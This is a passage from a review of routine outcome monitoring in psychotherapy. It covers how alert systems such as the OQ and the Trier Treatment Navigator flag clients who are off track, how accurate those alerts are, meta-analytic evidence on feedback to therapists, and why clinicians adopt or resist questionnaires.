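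Lambert's OQ system shows the comparison as one of four colours, which *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* explains. White means the client is functioning in the normal range, and green means progress is adequate and the treatment plan can stay as it is. Yellow means the client is changing too slowly. Red means the client is not making the expected progress and may drop out or have a bad outcome.

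The system can assign the colours in two ways. For the older "rational" method, clinicians and researchers decided in advance how much progress was enough and set this out in separate tables for different phases of treatment. The later "empirical" method instead uses recovery curves calculated from past clients' scores.

Comparisons have favoured the empirical method, which uses the curves, over the rational method. Ramsperger and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Lambert's group in which the empirical method flagged all the clients who deteriorated and 18% of the others, while the rational method flagged 81% and 21%. In a 2006 replication by Spielmans and colleagues, the empirical method flagged 81% of the clients who deteriorated and 19% of the others, while the rational method flagged 69% and 40%.

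### Predicting from the most similar past clients

A regression model assumes that a characteristic such as low motivation has the same effect on everyone. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this by looking up the past clients who most resemble the new one and using their results as the forecast. Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation*, trace the idea to avalanche prediction. They measure the difference between two clients as a distance:

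distance = √(sum of the squared differences on each characteristic)

Ramsperger and colleagues used a similar measure that can also handle categories such as diagnosis and gave the starting score double weight. For each patient, they found the 30 nearest neighbours and averaged those neighbours' rates of change.

*Why do patients go off track?* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version used by the Trier Treatment Navigator, which was developed at the University of Trier's outpatient clinic. Patients fill in an 11-item scale of depression and anxiety before every session. The software finds similar patients among 1,234 past cases and keeps only those whose treatment succeeded. It fits a curve to their scores and sets the limit at the top of a 90% band. From session 6 to session 30, it updates the limit every session to account for how much the patient has changed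 since intake. Two patients with the same score at the same session can therefore have different limits. McAleavey and colleagues point out that each patient's limit also changes during therapy.

When a patient crosses the limit, the therapist receives an email and the system marks the case in orange. The patient is back on track only when the score has dropped below the limit and improved reliably since the first crossing. Requiring reliable improvement keeps random variation from switching the warning on and off. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) shows the therapist's screen, which plots the patient's actual scores, the expected course and the limit together. The system also estimates each patient's risk of dropping out and recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions, which therapists are free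 to overrule.

In Schilling's sample, 140 of 413 patients (34%) went off track, although only 5% of scores should exceed a 90% band. One reason for the difference is that the curve describes successful patients, so an average patient already lags behind it. Another is that patients have a new chance to cross the limit at every session.

### How accurate the alerts are

An alert system's sensitivity is the share of deteriorating clients it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other clients it leaves unflagged. Ramsperger and colleagues calculated both measures of accuracy for several rules, counting patients as flagged if they triggered at least one alert during treatment. Only 110 of the 3,758 patients (3%) were reliably worse at the end.

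| Rule for an alert | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, 50% band | 87% | 67% | 7% |
| Nearest neighbours, 95% band | 51% | 92% | 15% |
| Growth model, 50% band | 81% | 70% | 8% |
| Growth model, 95% band | 49% | 93% | 17% |
| 50% worse than at the start, or reliably worse | 71% | 83% | 11% |
| 35% worse than at the start, or reliably worse | 82% | 80% | 11% |
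| Reliably worse than at the start | 51% | 96% | 30% |

The researchers prefer nearest neighbours with the 50% band because they consider a missed deterioration worse than a false alert. But that method flagged a third of the patients who did not deteriorate. Its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the 35% rule, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers chose 35% because it worked best on these same patients, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on other patients. Even so, a clinic without thousands of old records could reasonably start with a percentage rule, which is also easier for therapists and clients to understand.

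These patients filled in the questionnaire only every 5 to 20 sessions, yet when the 50% rule correctly flagged a patient, the first alert came on average 30 sessions before the final assessment. Treatment lasted 43 sessions on average, so shorter therapies would need more frequent questionnaires.

All the figures in the table somewhat overstate the rules' accuracy, because the same questionnaire triggered the alerts and determined who had deteriorated. The researchers also tested the rules on 2,506 patients with depression, using a separate depression questionnaire to judge the outcome. The sensitivity of nearest neighbours with the 50% band fell from 87% to 79%. Among patients flagged for reliable deterioration, the share who ended up worse fell from 30% to 14%.

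### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts if few clients deteriorate. Suppose 80 of a service's 1,000 clients will deteriorate, which matches the average rate of 8% that *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites for routine services. Suppose also that the alerts have a sensitivity of 85%, which Hannan and colleagues reported by the third session, and a specificity of 80%.

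| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 68 | 184 | 252 |
| No alert | 12 | 736 | 748 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 68 of the 252 alerts, or 27%, are for clients who go on to deteriorate. The alerts are still informative, because the rate is 8% among clients in general and under 2% among those without an alert. If 3% of clients deteriorated, as in Ramsperger's clinic, about 12% of the same system's alerts would be right.

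Whether 184 false alerts are too many depends on what the therapist does in response. In routine outcome monitoring, the usual response is a conversation. Barkham and colleagues advise therapists to present the score as something the client can confirm, question or qualify, early enough in the session to act on the answer. This takes a few minutes of an already scheduled session. The service in the example would hold 252 such conversations to reach 68 clients who were going to deteriorate. If the conversations prevented deterioration in only one in ten of those 68, the service would still help one client for every 37 conversations.

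Of the patients flagged by the nearest-neighbours method with the 50% band, 7% ended treatment reliably worse and 26% reliably better. The other two-thirds showed no reliable change. Their alerts count as false, but a therapist would probably still want to know about them. Patients with repeated alerts had worse outcomes. Under the 50% rule, those with a single alert ended treatment about where they had started, while those with three or more ended up 0.69 standard deviations worse.

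Therapists who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore alerts altogether. False alerts would also be much harder to justify if the response were drastic or automatic. A service that ended therapy after every alert would be acting on a wrong prediction almost three times out of four, and so would an AI assistant that changed how it treated a user after every alert without first asking what was going on.

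### Finding out what went wrong

Clinical support tools help the therapist find out why a client is off track. In the OQ system, they start with the Assessment for Signal Clients, a set of 40 extra questions that only flagged clients answer. Its scales for the working relationship, motivation, social support and life events each have a cut-off, and the therapist also sees which individual answers are worrying.

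The therapist then uses a decision tree to work through the scales in that order, starting with the relationship. If the relationship is sound, the therapist looks at motivation, then at social support and life events. The therapist also reconsiders the diagnosis, the need for medication and the choice of treatment.

Suppose a client goes off track at session 8. Her relationship score is 47, above the cut-off of 39, but her motivation score is 29, below the cut-off of 32. She agreed with the statement "I am not really sure what to work on in therapy." The therapist might spend the next session agreeing on goals with her before trying any new technique. If the low score had been for social support, the therapist might have checked whether she had recently moved, lost a partner or found it hard to approach people, because each problem needs a different kind of help.

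The Trier system adds tools for suicide risk and for managing emotions. Patients fill in the longer questionnaires every fifth session, whether or not they are on track. The therapist can open a tool only if the patient is off track and has also crossed the cut-off for that problem. However, the therapist immediately sees any answers that suggest suicidal thoughts, whether or not these conditions are met. Each tool shows the critical answers in red and gives the therapist questions about the case and suggestions for what to do. Lutz and colleagues mention worksheets, example videos, and recordings of actors playing difficult patients that therapists can practise responding to.

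It is less certain that the tools identify the real cause. In Schilling's study, 74% of the patients who went off track at some point were over the cut-off for at least one problem at session 6, but so were 53% of those who stayed on track. A problem on the form may therefore have little to do with the setback. The tools also sometimes identify no problem. Schilling and colleagues cite an earlier study of 107 off-track patients in which more than 40% were not over any of the four cut-offs.

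The order of the decision tree is also debatable. Only 6% of the off-track group reported a poor relationship with their therapist at session 6, while 14% reported stressful life events and 18% poor social support. Across sessions, suicide risk, low motivation and life events predicted going off track, but a poor relationship did not. The result for suicide risk is partly circular, because one of the suicide questions also counts towards the symptom score. Patients may also hesitate to criticise their therapist on a form, so poor relationships may be underreported. A practical reason to still start with the relationship is that a therapist can do more about it than about a life event such as divorce.

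### People who improve in jumps

A smooth curve may fit the average client well but fit hardly any individual. In *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy*, Claus, Raulfs and colleagues (2026) plan to follow 300 patients and expect about 35% of them to have a "sudden gain". They define this as a reliable improvement from one session to the next that lowers the score by at least 25%, with scores also clearly lower over the three sessions after it than over the three before.

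If three clients each drop from 18 to 9 overnight, one after session 3, one after session 6 and one after session 12, their average falls from 18 to 15, then 12, then 9. The average falls quickly and then more slowly, much like the logarithmic curve, although no client ever scores 15 or 12. At session 10, the third client still scores 18 while the average is 12, so he could well trigger an alert two sessions before he recovers.

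Better matching may not solve this. Nearest-neighbour methods select people who were similar at intake, but Claus and colleagues report that intake characteristics have not consistently predicted who will have a sudden gain. McAleavey and colleagues also note that patients with similar diagnoses can show markedly different patterns of change.

The alert for the third client is still reasonable, because he has had ten sessions without any benefit and nobody can know that a jump is coming. His therapist can safely ask him how therapy is going, but might harm him by abandoning an approach that was about to work. Sudden deterioration is a bigger problem for the claim that these systems predict failure, because the alert comes after the setback. Schilling and colleagues note that such sudden losses tend to occur later in therapy.

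### When past results become the standard

The curve shows how earlier clients did, but clients may be able to do better. In the PHQ-9 example above, similar clients typically reached 11 by session 10, and the 50% band put the limit at 13.7. At a less effective clinic, they might have reached only 14, which would put the limit at 16.7. A client who still scored 16 would then be rated off track at the first clinic but on track at the second, even though she is more likely to need a change of plan at the second.

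The same thing can happen to groups within a clinic. In Ramsperger's data, patients with a personality disorder improved 0.17 points less than otherwise similar patients, against an average improvement of 0.47 points. Including this difference in a model makes its predictions more accurate, but it also lets patients with a personality disorder fall further behind other patients before anyone receives an alert. If they improved less because the clinic's treatment suited them badly, the curve would make the treatment's failure look like normal progress.

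The Trier system partly avoids this by using only successful patients as neighbours, but this produces more alerts. The method would be harder to apply to AI assistant users who are not in treatment. Their wellbeing may show no general trend, so the expected curve could be flat. Someone who had been unhappy for a year would then count as on track unless they got worse.

Showing a fixed standard next to the expected recovery curve lets a therapist see when a client is on track but still depressed. The PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, for example, stays the same however badly earlier clients did.

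## Does feedback to therapists improve outcomes?

On average, clients do slightly better when their therapists receive feedback on the clients' scores. The largest pooled analysis, by de Jong and colleagues, covers 58 studies and 21,699 clients. Symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback than without it (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). The effect was hardly larger, at 0.17, among clients who were not on track, although many feedback systems exist mainly to help them.

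Feedback may also keep more clients in therapy. In the 39 studies with figures for each group, an average of 20.9% dropped out with feedback and 24.5% without it. Many of these studies didn't distinguish clients who left therapy from those who only left the study, and the result is less certain in the randomised trials alone. About 4.6% of clients deteriorated with feedback and 5.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback did not change the average number of sessions. Only four studies followed clients after treatment, too few to show whether the benefit lasts.

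### What the effect means for a hundred clients

On the PHQ-9, where patients' scores have a standard deviation of about 6, an effect of 0.15 is 0.9 points. Nobody would notice that change in one client, but it can matter across a whole service. If 50 of every 100 clients would recover without feedback, final scores follow a bell curve, and feedback improves every score by 0.15 standard deviations, then 56 would recover with feedback. That is one more recovery for every 17 clients whose therapists get feedback. If only 20 of every 100 would recover without feedback, the gain is between four and five.

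*Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger figure, an advantage of about 8%, but on a different measure, the "success rate difference". If we repeatedly picked one client at random from the feedback group and one from the comparison group, the client from the feedback group would have the better outcome in about 54% of pairs and the worse one in about 46%. The success rate difference is the gap between those percentages, 8.45 percentage points, and it doesn't mean that eight more people in every hundred recover.

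Six more recoveries per hundred would be a good return for a service that already collects the scores, since the extra cost is mostly software and training. The calculation applies the same benefit to every client, but the same average could come from a large benefit for a few clients and none for the rest.

### Why the reviews disagree

*Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and Wolpert, 2025) lists eleven meta-analyses, the latest from 2023. Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, published the most sceptical one, *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues, 2016), which found insufficient evidence to support ROM. *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback* (Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber, 2018) was much more positive. Østergård and Pejtersen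 each led a 2020 review of PCOMS, the system built on the two four-item scales, and Rognstad led a 2023 review of various systems.

| Review | Feedback system | Studies | Effect, all clients (95% interval) | Effect, clients not on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendrick and colleagues, 2016 | OQ and PCOMS | 12 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.16) | 0.22 |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2018 | OQ | 10 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 0.33 |
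| Lambert and colleagues, 2018 | PCOMS | 8 | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.51) | Not reported |
| Østergård and colleagues, 2020 | PCOMS | 18 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.41) | 0.21 |
| Pejtersen and colleagues, 2020 | PCOMS | 13 | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) | Not reported |
| De Jong and colleagues, 2021 | Various | 58 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.17 |
| Rognstad and colleagues, 2023 | Various | 39 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.29 |

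The Cochrane result conflicts with the others less than its conclusion suggests, because its interval runs up to 0.16 and so includes an effect of 0.15. The reviewers pooled only randomised trials in adults with common disorders such as depression and anxiety, and rated all 12 trials at high risk of bias. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify the practice, but did not show that feedback is ineffective.

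The reviews differ more about clients who are not on track. To check whether its statistical method explained the difference, De Jong's group applied it to the studies Lambert's group had used. The result was 0.36, close to the 0.33 Lambert's group had reported, so the choice of studies matters more than the method. The PCOMS researchers Barry Duncan and Jeff Reese calculated new off-track results from six of their studies for the 2021 analysis. PCOMS has almost no effect on off-track clients (0.03 in one check), so including more PCOMS studies lowers the average.

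This pattern fits the design of the two systems. In PCOMS, every client discusses the scores with the therapist, and the effect was 0.24 overall but only 0.08 for clients who were off track. The OQ system focuses on clients who are doing badly, and its effects were 0.13 overall and 0.25 for those off track. Østergård's group found that PCOMS helped in counselling services but not in psychiatric ones, which also suggests that it suits people with milder problems.

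The largest effects come from studies that added clinical support tools to feedback. For off-track clients, de Jong's group found an effect of 0.36 with these tools, and Lambert's group found 0.49. If 30 of every 100 off-track clients would have recovered anyway, an effect of 0.36 would lead about 13 more to recover. Barkham and colleagues put the upper end of the range at 0.53, which is probably too high. That figure comes from an "efficacy" analysis in a 2010 review by Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, and such analyses usually leave out clients who didn't receive the intervention as planned. The same review found an effect of 0.44 when it counted everyone assigned to feedback with support tools.

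The advantage of support tools is also less certain than it appears from these numbers. De Jong's figure rests on six studies, and only studies of the OQ system used the tools, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the rest of the system.

Machleid and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis found no effect on depression in five trials, but it covered answers collected remotely, so it provides little evidence about feedback discussed in a therapy session.

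### Alerts in England's talking-therapy services

Individual trials can show what the feedback consisted of more clearly than averages can, but most are too small to detect an effect of 0.15. A trial needs about 700 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, and more if it randomises therapists instead of clients. The median study in de Jong's analysis had 184 clients in total.

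Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018) ran one of the larger trials, *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, in eight NHS organisations in England. They randomised the 77 therapists rather than their 2,233 patients because a therapist who learned to use the alerts with some patients might start treating the others differently too.

All patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, and all therapists could see the scores on a graph. In the feedback group, the graph also showed the expected course, with a red signal if a score rose above an 80% band. These therapists had six and a half hours of training. When a signal appeared, they were to discuss it with the patient, take the case to their supervisor and make a plan to deal with whatever was hindering progress.

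More than half of the patients (1,288) went off track on at least one scale. Among them, those in the feedback group finished with less depression (d = 0.23, about one point on the PHQ-9) and less anxiety (d = 0.19). Off-track patients in the control group had 1.73 times the odds of getting reliably worse, but the groups did not clearly differ in how many patients reliably improved. Across all patients, the effects on depression (0.17) and anxiety (0.13) were not statistically significant.

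The trial is good evidence that alerts can help when the therapist has some idea how to respond. It can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training and supervision that came with them, and Delgadillo and colleagues had no objective record of how closely therapists followed the steps. All the therapists had volunteered, so they may have been keener on feedback than colleagues who didn't volunteer. Differences between therapists explained about 11% of the variation in outcomes, considerably more than feedback did.

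### Treatment recommendations in Trier

Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy*, tested the Trier Treatment Navigator. The system recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions (solving problems, building motivation, or a mix of both) and provides progress feedback with support tools. They randomised 538 pairs of therapists and patients at a cognitive behavioural therapy clinic. In 335 pairs, the therapist had access to the system, and the other 203 had treatment as usual.

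Patients did better by about 0.3 standard deviations when their therapists followed the recommended strategy. This often-quoted figure is about choosing a treatment at the start, not about monitoring. Random assignment doesn't fully rule out other explanations for it, because therapists decided whether to follow the advice and may have done so more often with patients who were easier to treat. Feedback had no overall effect, even with the support tools, but its relationship with outcome depended on how useful therapists found it.

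### Monitoring depression in general practice

PROMDEP tested a much lighter form of monitoring in 141 general practices in England and Wales. The study, reported in *Patient-reported outcome measures for monitoring primary care patients with depression* (Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues, 2024), recruited 529 adults with a new episode of depression or depressive symptoms. In the intervention practices, patients were to fill in the PHQ-9 soon after diagnosis and again 10 to 35 days later, and to receive feedback on their scores. The researchers trained practitioners in these practices to interpret the scores. The other practices gave usual care.

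After 12 weeks, the groups differed by less than half a point on a separate depression questionnaire, the BDI-II (95% interval from 2.16 points better with monitoring to 1.26 points worse). The difference was not significant after 26 weeks either. Quality of life was slightly better in the monitored group at 26 weeks, by 0.053 on an index where 1 represents full health. The researchers suggest that seeing their scores may have made patients more aware of improvement and less anxious. The quality-of-life difference was one of several secondary results, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

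The obvious explanation for the main result is that much of the monitoring never happened. A journal article on the trial, *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9* (Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues, 2024), reports that doctors recorded a follow-up PHQ-9 for only 41% of patients in the monitored group. Those patients were more likely to take antidepressants and have contact with mental health services. This could be because the second score prompted treatment, or because doctors followed up more carefully with patients who were more troubled.

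PROMDEP therefore shows what happened when trained practices tried to add two questionnaires to ordinary care, not that a second score is useless to a doctor who sees it. Patients liked comparing their scores, but some practitioners found the questionnaire too time-consuming. The researchers recommend that future trials collect the answers remotely and give doctors clear advice on changing the treatment.

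### Feedback without the therapist

If busy clinicians are the obstacle, feedback could go straight to clients. Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Novel Web-Based Intervention to Enhance Therapeutic Relationships*, tested this with 475 Americans already in therapy. After each session for ten weeks, clients in the intervention group answered 12 online questions about their feelings towards their therapist. They then read a short message, the same each time, which said that mixed feelings are common and encouraged them to discuss these in therapy. The researchers did not contact the therapists.

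Distress on the CORE-OM fell in both groups, but not significantly more in the intervention group. However, 73% of the intervention group and 46% of the control group dropped out of the study, and the main analysis included only 166 people. Those who dropped out of the intervention group had started with weaker relationships with their therapists, so the group lost more of the people who had the most to discuss.

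The trial is a poor test of ROM for other reasons too. The clients rated their feelings about the therapist, not their symptoms, and the message was the same whatever they answered, so nobody learned when a client was off track. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.5, more than three times what other feedback studies find on average. At most, the result gives reason to doubt that regular questions and a general encouragement to talk are enough.

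### How much of the effect could be bias

Clients and therapists know whether they are getting feedback, and the outcome is usually the client's own rating. De Jong's group rated 31% of the randomised trials and all the non-randomised studies at high overall risk of bias. But the studies at low risk had a slightly larger average effect than the others (0.20 compared with 0.15), and leaving out the non-randomised studies raised the overall effect to 0.18. So poor study design in general doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

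A more specific weakness is that most studies use the same questionnaire to give feedback and to judge whether feedback worked. In those studies the effect was 0.19, compared with 0.08 in studies with a separate outcome measure. If 0.08 is closer to the true effect, feedback adds about three recoveries per hundred clients instead of six.

Differences between the studies could explain some of this gap, but it also appears within studies. In PCOMS studies that used several questionnaires, the effect was 0.35 on the Outcome Rating Scale and 0.15 on the others. Clients often fill in that scale with the therapist watching and then discuss the result. They may give higher ratings to please the therapist, or therapy may come to focus on whatever the scale measures. The scale could also be more sensitive to real improvement. Distinguishing these explanations requires a separate outcome measure, which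 PROMDEP had and the English trial lacked.

Another concern is that some researchers helped develop a particular feedback system and have money or reputation at stake in it. The effect was 0.21 in studies with a developer among the authors and 0.12 in the rest. The difference could be due to chance, or to developers training therapists better. The studies without developers still found a benefit.

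De Jong's group found no sign that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. It also calculated that 3,695 additional studies with no effect would be needed to make the overall result statistically insignificant. That calculation doesn't address whether the published studies overstate the benefit, as the results from separate questionnaires suggest they might.

Effects have also shrunk by about 0.02 a year since 2001, which would add up to almost 0.4 over two decades. Early enthusiasm may account for some of this decline. It probably also reflects the fact that outcome measurement has become routine, so some newer studies compare full feedback with a lighter version. Effects are about twice as large in the United States as elsewhere (0.23 against 0.11). These characteristics overlap, and de Jong's group tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests, so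 some of the differences are probably due to chance.

### Whether therapists looked at the scores

Feedback can't help a client whose therapist never reads it. In a Dutch trial with 413 outpatients (de Jong et al., 2012), only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback improved outcomes only for their clients. In an American trial with young people (Bickman et al., 2011), a third of the clinicians never opened a report. In Bickman's 2016 trial, feedback had no effect at one of the two sites, where the system never became part of the clinic's work.

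The effect of feedback also varied within other trials. Barkham and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which feedback had medium-sized effects at some locations and none at others, and a Norwegian one in which it helped patients more if they joined later, after the clinic had had time to get used to the system. Such differences could easily produce a small average. If half of the therapists ignored the scores and feedback had an effect of 0.30 on the other half's clients, the overall effect would be 0.15.

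Nobody randomly assigned therapists to read the reports, which weakens this explanation. Therapists who choose to read them may be more conscientious, more willing to change course, or working in better-run clinics, so their clients might do better even without feedback. Comparing users with non-users within the feedback group can't rule this out. It would be more convincing to compare therapists who get feedback with therapists who don't but are equally willing to use it.

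Some evidence also counts against the explanation that feedback fails because clinicians don't use it. Studies that checked whether clinicians used feedback as intended found smaller effects on dropout and deterioration than studies that didn't check. Perhaps researchers who check are also more careful in other ways and so get more modest results. Still, lack of use is the most plausible single reason for the failures at particular sites, because scores can't change the therapy if clinicians don't read them.

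Feedback may help less effective therapists most. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* combined six trials with 4,549 clients and 131 therapists, all using the OQ-45. Therapists' results differed less when they had feedback. This would make sense if weaker therapists mainly learn from the alerts what stronger ones already notice.

### When feedback may do harm

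Bad scores can discourage people, and some patients get many of them. In de Jong's pooled analysis, the effect of feedback was 0.21 in mild settings, 0.15 in moderate ones and 0.06 in severe ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Barkham and colleagues cite trials in which severely ill patients reacted badly to negative feedback when their therapists had no support tools.

They also cite a Dutch trial in day and inpatient treatment for personality disorders. During the first six months, patients with certain types, including borderline personality disorder, had more symptoms if they and their therapists received feedback than if they did not. The difference had disappeared by nine months. Feedback may have made symptoms worse at first because a fixed hospital timetable leaves therapists little room to respond to a worsening score, so patients repeatedly see evidence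 that their treatment is failing while it stays the same.

### Measuring, alerting or acting

Measuring, the first of ROM's three steps, has the least evidence of improving outcomes. In many trials, clients in both groups answer the same questionnaires, so answering them can't explain a difference in outcomes between the groups. For off-track clients, giving therapists the raw scores had an effect size of only 0.04. The PROMDEP trial, in which feedback included little guidance on changing treatment, found no benefit for depression.

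Feedback that compared the client's progress with an expected course did somewhat better, with an effect of 0.12 for off-track clients. The English trial supports alerts more directly because therapists in both groups could see the scores. But the therapists who received alerts also had training and instructions for responding to them, and a trial in Chile found no benefit from feedback without specific help for solving the problem.

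Feedback may work partly by redirecting therapists' attention. The 2025 review by de Jong and colleagues describes a trial in which therapists estimated each client's chance of improving at sessions 1, 5 and 10. Therapists without feedback were too optimistic throughout. When therapists received alerts and support tools, their clients did better and the therapists had become less optimistic by session 10, perhaps because the alerts made them watch for trouble. In another study, therapists who received feedback were quicker to discuss the topics their patients considered important. Neither result proves that the change in attention caused the improvement.

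Feedback has larger effects when it comes with support tools, so acting on feedback looks like the most promising step, but the Trier result shows that supplying tools doesn't guarantee a benefit. Similarly, there is little reason to expect that showing an AI assistant a user's falling wellbeing scores would help the user unless the assistant also has a good way to respond.

A trial could separate the effects of each kind of feedback by asking every client the same questions and randomly assigning therapists to receive no feedback, scores, alerts, or alerts with support tools. It would need to record what therapists did after each alert and measure outcomes with a questionnaire the therapists never saw. Because the effects are so small, it would need several thousand clients.

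## Why clinicians adopt or resist measurement

Feedback systems need regular scores, which most therapists don't collect. Fewer than 20% of US mental health providers regularly use questionnaires to guide treatment, and about 5% do so at every session, according to *Bright Spots in Measurement-Informed Mental Health Care* (Meadows Mental Health Policy Institute and West Health Policy Center). England's talking-therapy service is an exception because it requires scores at every session.

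### How many clinicians use questionnaires

Surveys of how many clinicians use measures produce very different figures because they ask different questions. Tully, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Use of measures and measurement-based care in child and youth mental health*, surveyed 205 Australian practitioners and found that about 84% used questionnaires at some point, but only 10% used them at most or all sessions. The table adds three earlier surveys that they cite and two larger US ones. A health insurer ran *A Survey of Behavioral Health Care Providers* in North Carolina in 2021, and *Provider Attitudes and Experience With Measurement-Based Mental Health Care* covers medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2017.

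| Clinicians | Number | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States, national | 504 | 5% used standardised measures every one or two sessions |
| Canada, psychologists | 1,668 | 12% used measures routinely |
| United Kingdom, child and youth services | 186 | 65% used them throughout treatment, 29% systematically |
| Australia, child and youth services | 205 | 66% used them during treatment, 10% at most or all sessions |
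| North Carolina | 922 | 46% used them with at least half of their patients, 24% never |
| VA medical centres | 230 | 58% used them with at least half of their patients, 44% repeatedly |

All of these figures are self-reported, and clinicians who like questionnaires were probably more willing to answer a survey about them. The VA researchers also checked medical records at the same medical centres and found that only 4.6% of patients starting treatment for depression had two or more PHQ-9 scores from the first six months.

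Clinicians may have exaggerated, but the gap has other possible explanations. The records covered all clinicians' patients, including those of clinicians who didn't volunteer for the survey. They also left out paper forms and total scores that clinicians had typed into session notes. Therapists can still use scores in the notes, but software can't easily plot them on a curve or use them to trigger alerts.

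Use of measurement also varies widely by profession. In the VA survey, 54% of psychologists said they repeatedly measured at least half of their patients, compared with 8% of psychiatrists. Psychologists felt much better informed about how to use the results.

### From collecting scores to using them

Clinicians who collect scores don't always discuss them or act on them. Among the VA clinicians, 72% said they usually or always explained results to patients and 65% used them to make decisions with patients, but only 37% used them when discussing a patient with a colleague. These are percentages of clinicians, so they don't measure how many patients had their results explained. A psychiatrist who measured only three patients in a year could answer "always" after explaining all three results.

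Records of individual visits are more informative. In *Electronic Measurement-based care (eMBC) for perinatal depression and anxiety*, a small pilot trial, patients filled in at least one scale at 42 of 48 visits, and psychiatrists documented a discussion of the scales at 33. None of the 21 patients in usual care received a scale. The trial greatly increased collection, but the scales may have gone undiscussed at about a fifth of the visits where patients completed them.

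Therapists also vary in how they use scores. Researchers in Brno, Czech Republic, combined 47 qualitative studies of this, most based on interviews. Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025) summarises the results. Therapists reported that questionnaires helped them notice small setbacks and raise subjects that clients found hard to mention. Some went through every answer at every session, while others read the report and never brought it up. Some looked only at particular items, such as those on risk. Several felt that a client's feedback gave them permission to change their approach.

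The analysis is a good guide to what therapists can do with scores, but it can't show how often they do it or whether it helps. It is probably also too favourable, because three of its four authors had helped develop a monitoring system, and they set aside many of the therapists' complaints for a second paper.

*Barriers and facilitators in the implementation of routine outcome monitoring* (2026) covers 58 studies and sorts what helps or hinders therapists into 22 categories in five groups: whether the scores seem clinically relevant, the institution, practical matters, the clients, and the therapist's own reactions. One influence is how open therapists are to feedback on their own work. Surveys give a better idea of how common each objection is and whether therapists who hold it use monitoring less.

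### Whether the objections hold up

Among clinicians in North Carolina, 35% agreed that measurement takes too long and 33% disagreed. They averaged 25 hours a week with patients, so five extra minutes per hour would add about two hours a week. Just over half (53%) said they were not paid for this work. Clients can answer before the session, though, and software can calculate the score. The Australian practitioners asked for free questionnaires (49%) and better software (45%) more often than for shorter questionnaires (31%) or more time (30%). Much of the time problem therefore looks fixable, but someone still has to read the result and discuss it.

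The objection that questionnaires don't fit the client has better support. The VA clinicians rated eleven statements about the usefulness of measures, and their least favourable ratings were on whether measures capture the complexity of veterans' problems. Findings by Sales and colleagues support this concern, as nearly all patients in the clinical range had a problem that the PHQ-9 leaves out. This is a reason to add personal goals to a symptom scale, but among the Australian clinicians who used measures, 84% measured symptoms and only 36% measured progress on goals.

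Some therapists worry that forms will damage their relationship with the client. In the Brno group's first analysis, a few described monitoring as an intrusion, while others found that it made clients more open. The VA clinicians mostly rejected the idea that measures interfere with rapport. But Progovac (2025) found that clinicians were still concerned about the relationship, and about fairness to disadvantaged patients, more than a year after remote questionnaires were introduced. The effect probably depends on what happens to the answers, since clients have good reason to resent filling in a form every week if they never hear about it again.

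Fear of being judged was the most widely shared concern among clinicians in North Carolina, although its average rating was only 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was also the concern least related to questionnaire use, and the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other barriers. Doubt about clinical usefulness was most strongly related to use, and clinicians who were one standard deviation more doubtful were 17 percentage points more likely never to use questionnaires.

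This doesn't prove that changing clinicians' minds would change their behaviour, because people who have never used questionnaires have had little chance to find them useful. The survey also came from the state's largest health insurer, so the clinicians most afraid of being judged may not have answered. Their fear has some basis, since the Joint Commission's *Measurement-Based Care* suggests using pooled scores to find practitioners who could benefit from more training, as well as exceptional ones who could mentor others.

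### What US accreditors and payers require

The Joint Commission is a non-profit organisation that inspects and accredits US health care providers. In 2017 it required behavioural health organisations to monitor clients' progress and measure outcomes, but not to use a standardised questionnaire. Inspectors found organisations breaking this rule in only 8% of full inspections that year. *Measurement-Based Care Accreditation Requirements* (Williams, 2021) explains that the rule was not advancing the field.

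The replacement standard took effect in January 2018. The Joint Commission's *Revised outcome measures standard for behavioral health care* (2018) requires an organisation to monitor each client's progress with a standardised instrument, use the results to inform the treatment plan as needed, and pool the data to evaluate its services.

The standard lets organisations choose their own instruments, which they must use at several points during care but not necessarily at every session. The instrument must be reliable, valid, sensitive to change and suitable for repeated use. It must also have norms that distinguish people who need services from people who don't. A sheet of goals written by the client would probably lack such norms, so an organisation using one would also need a standardised scale.

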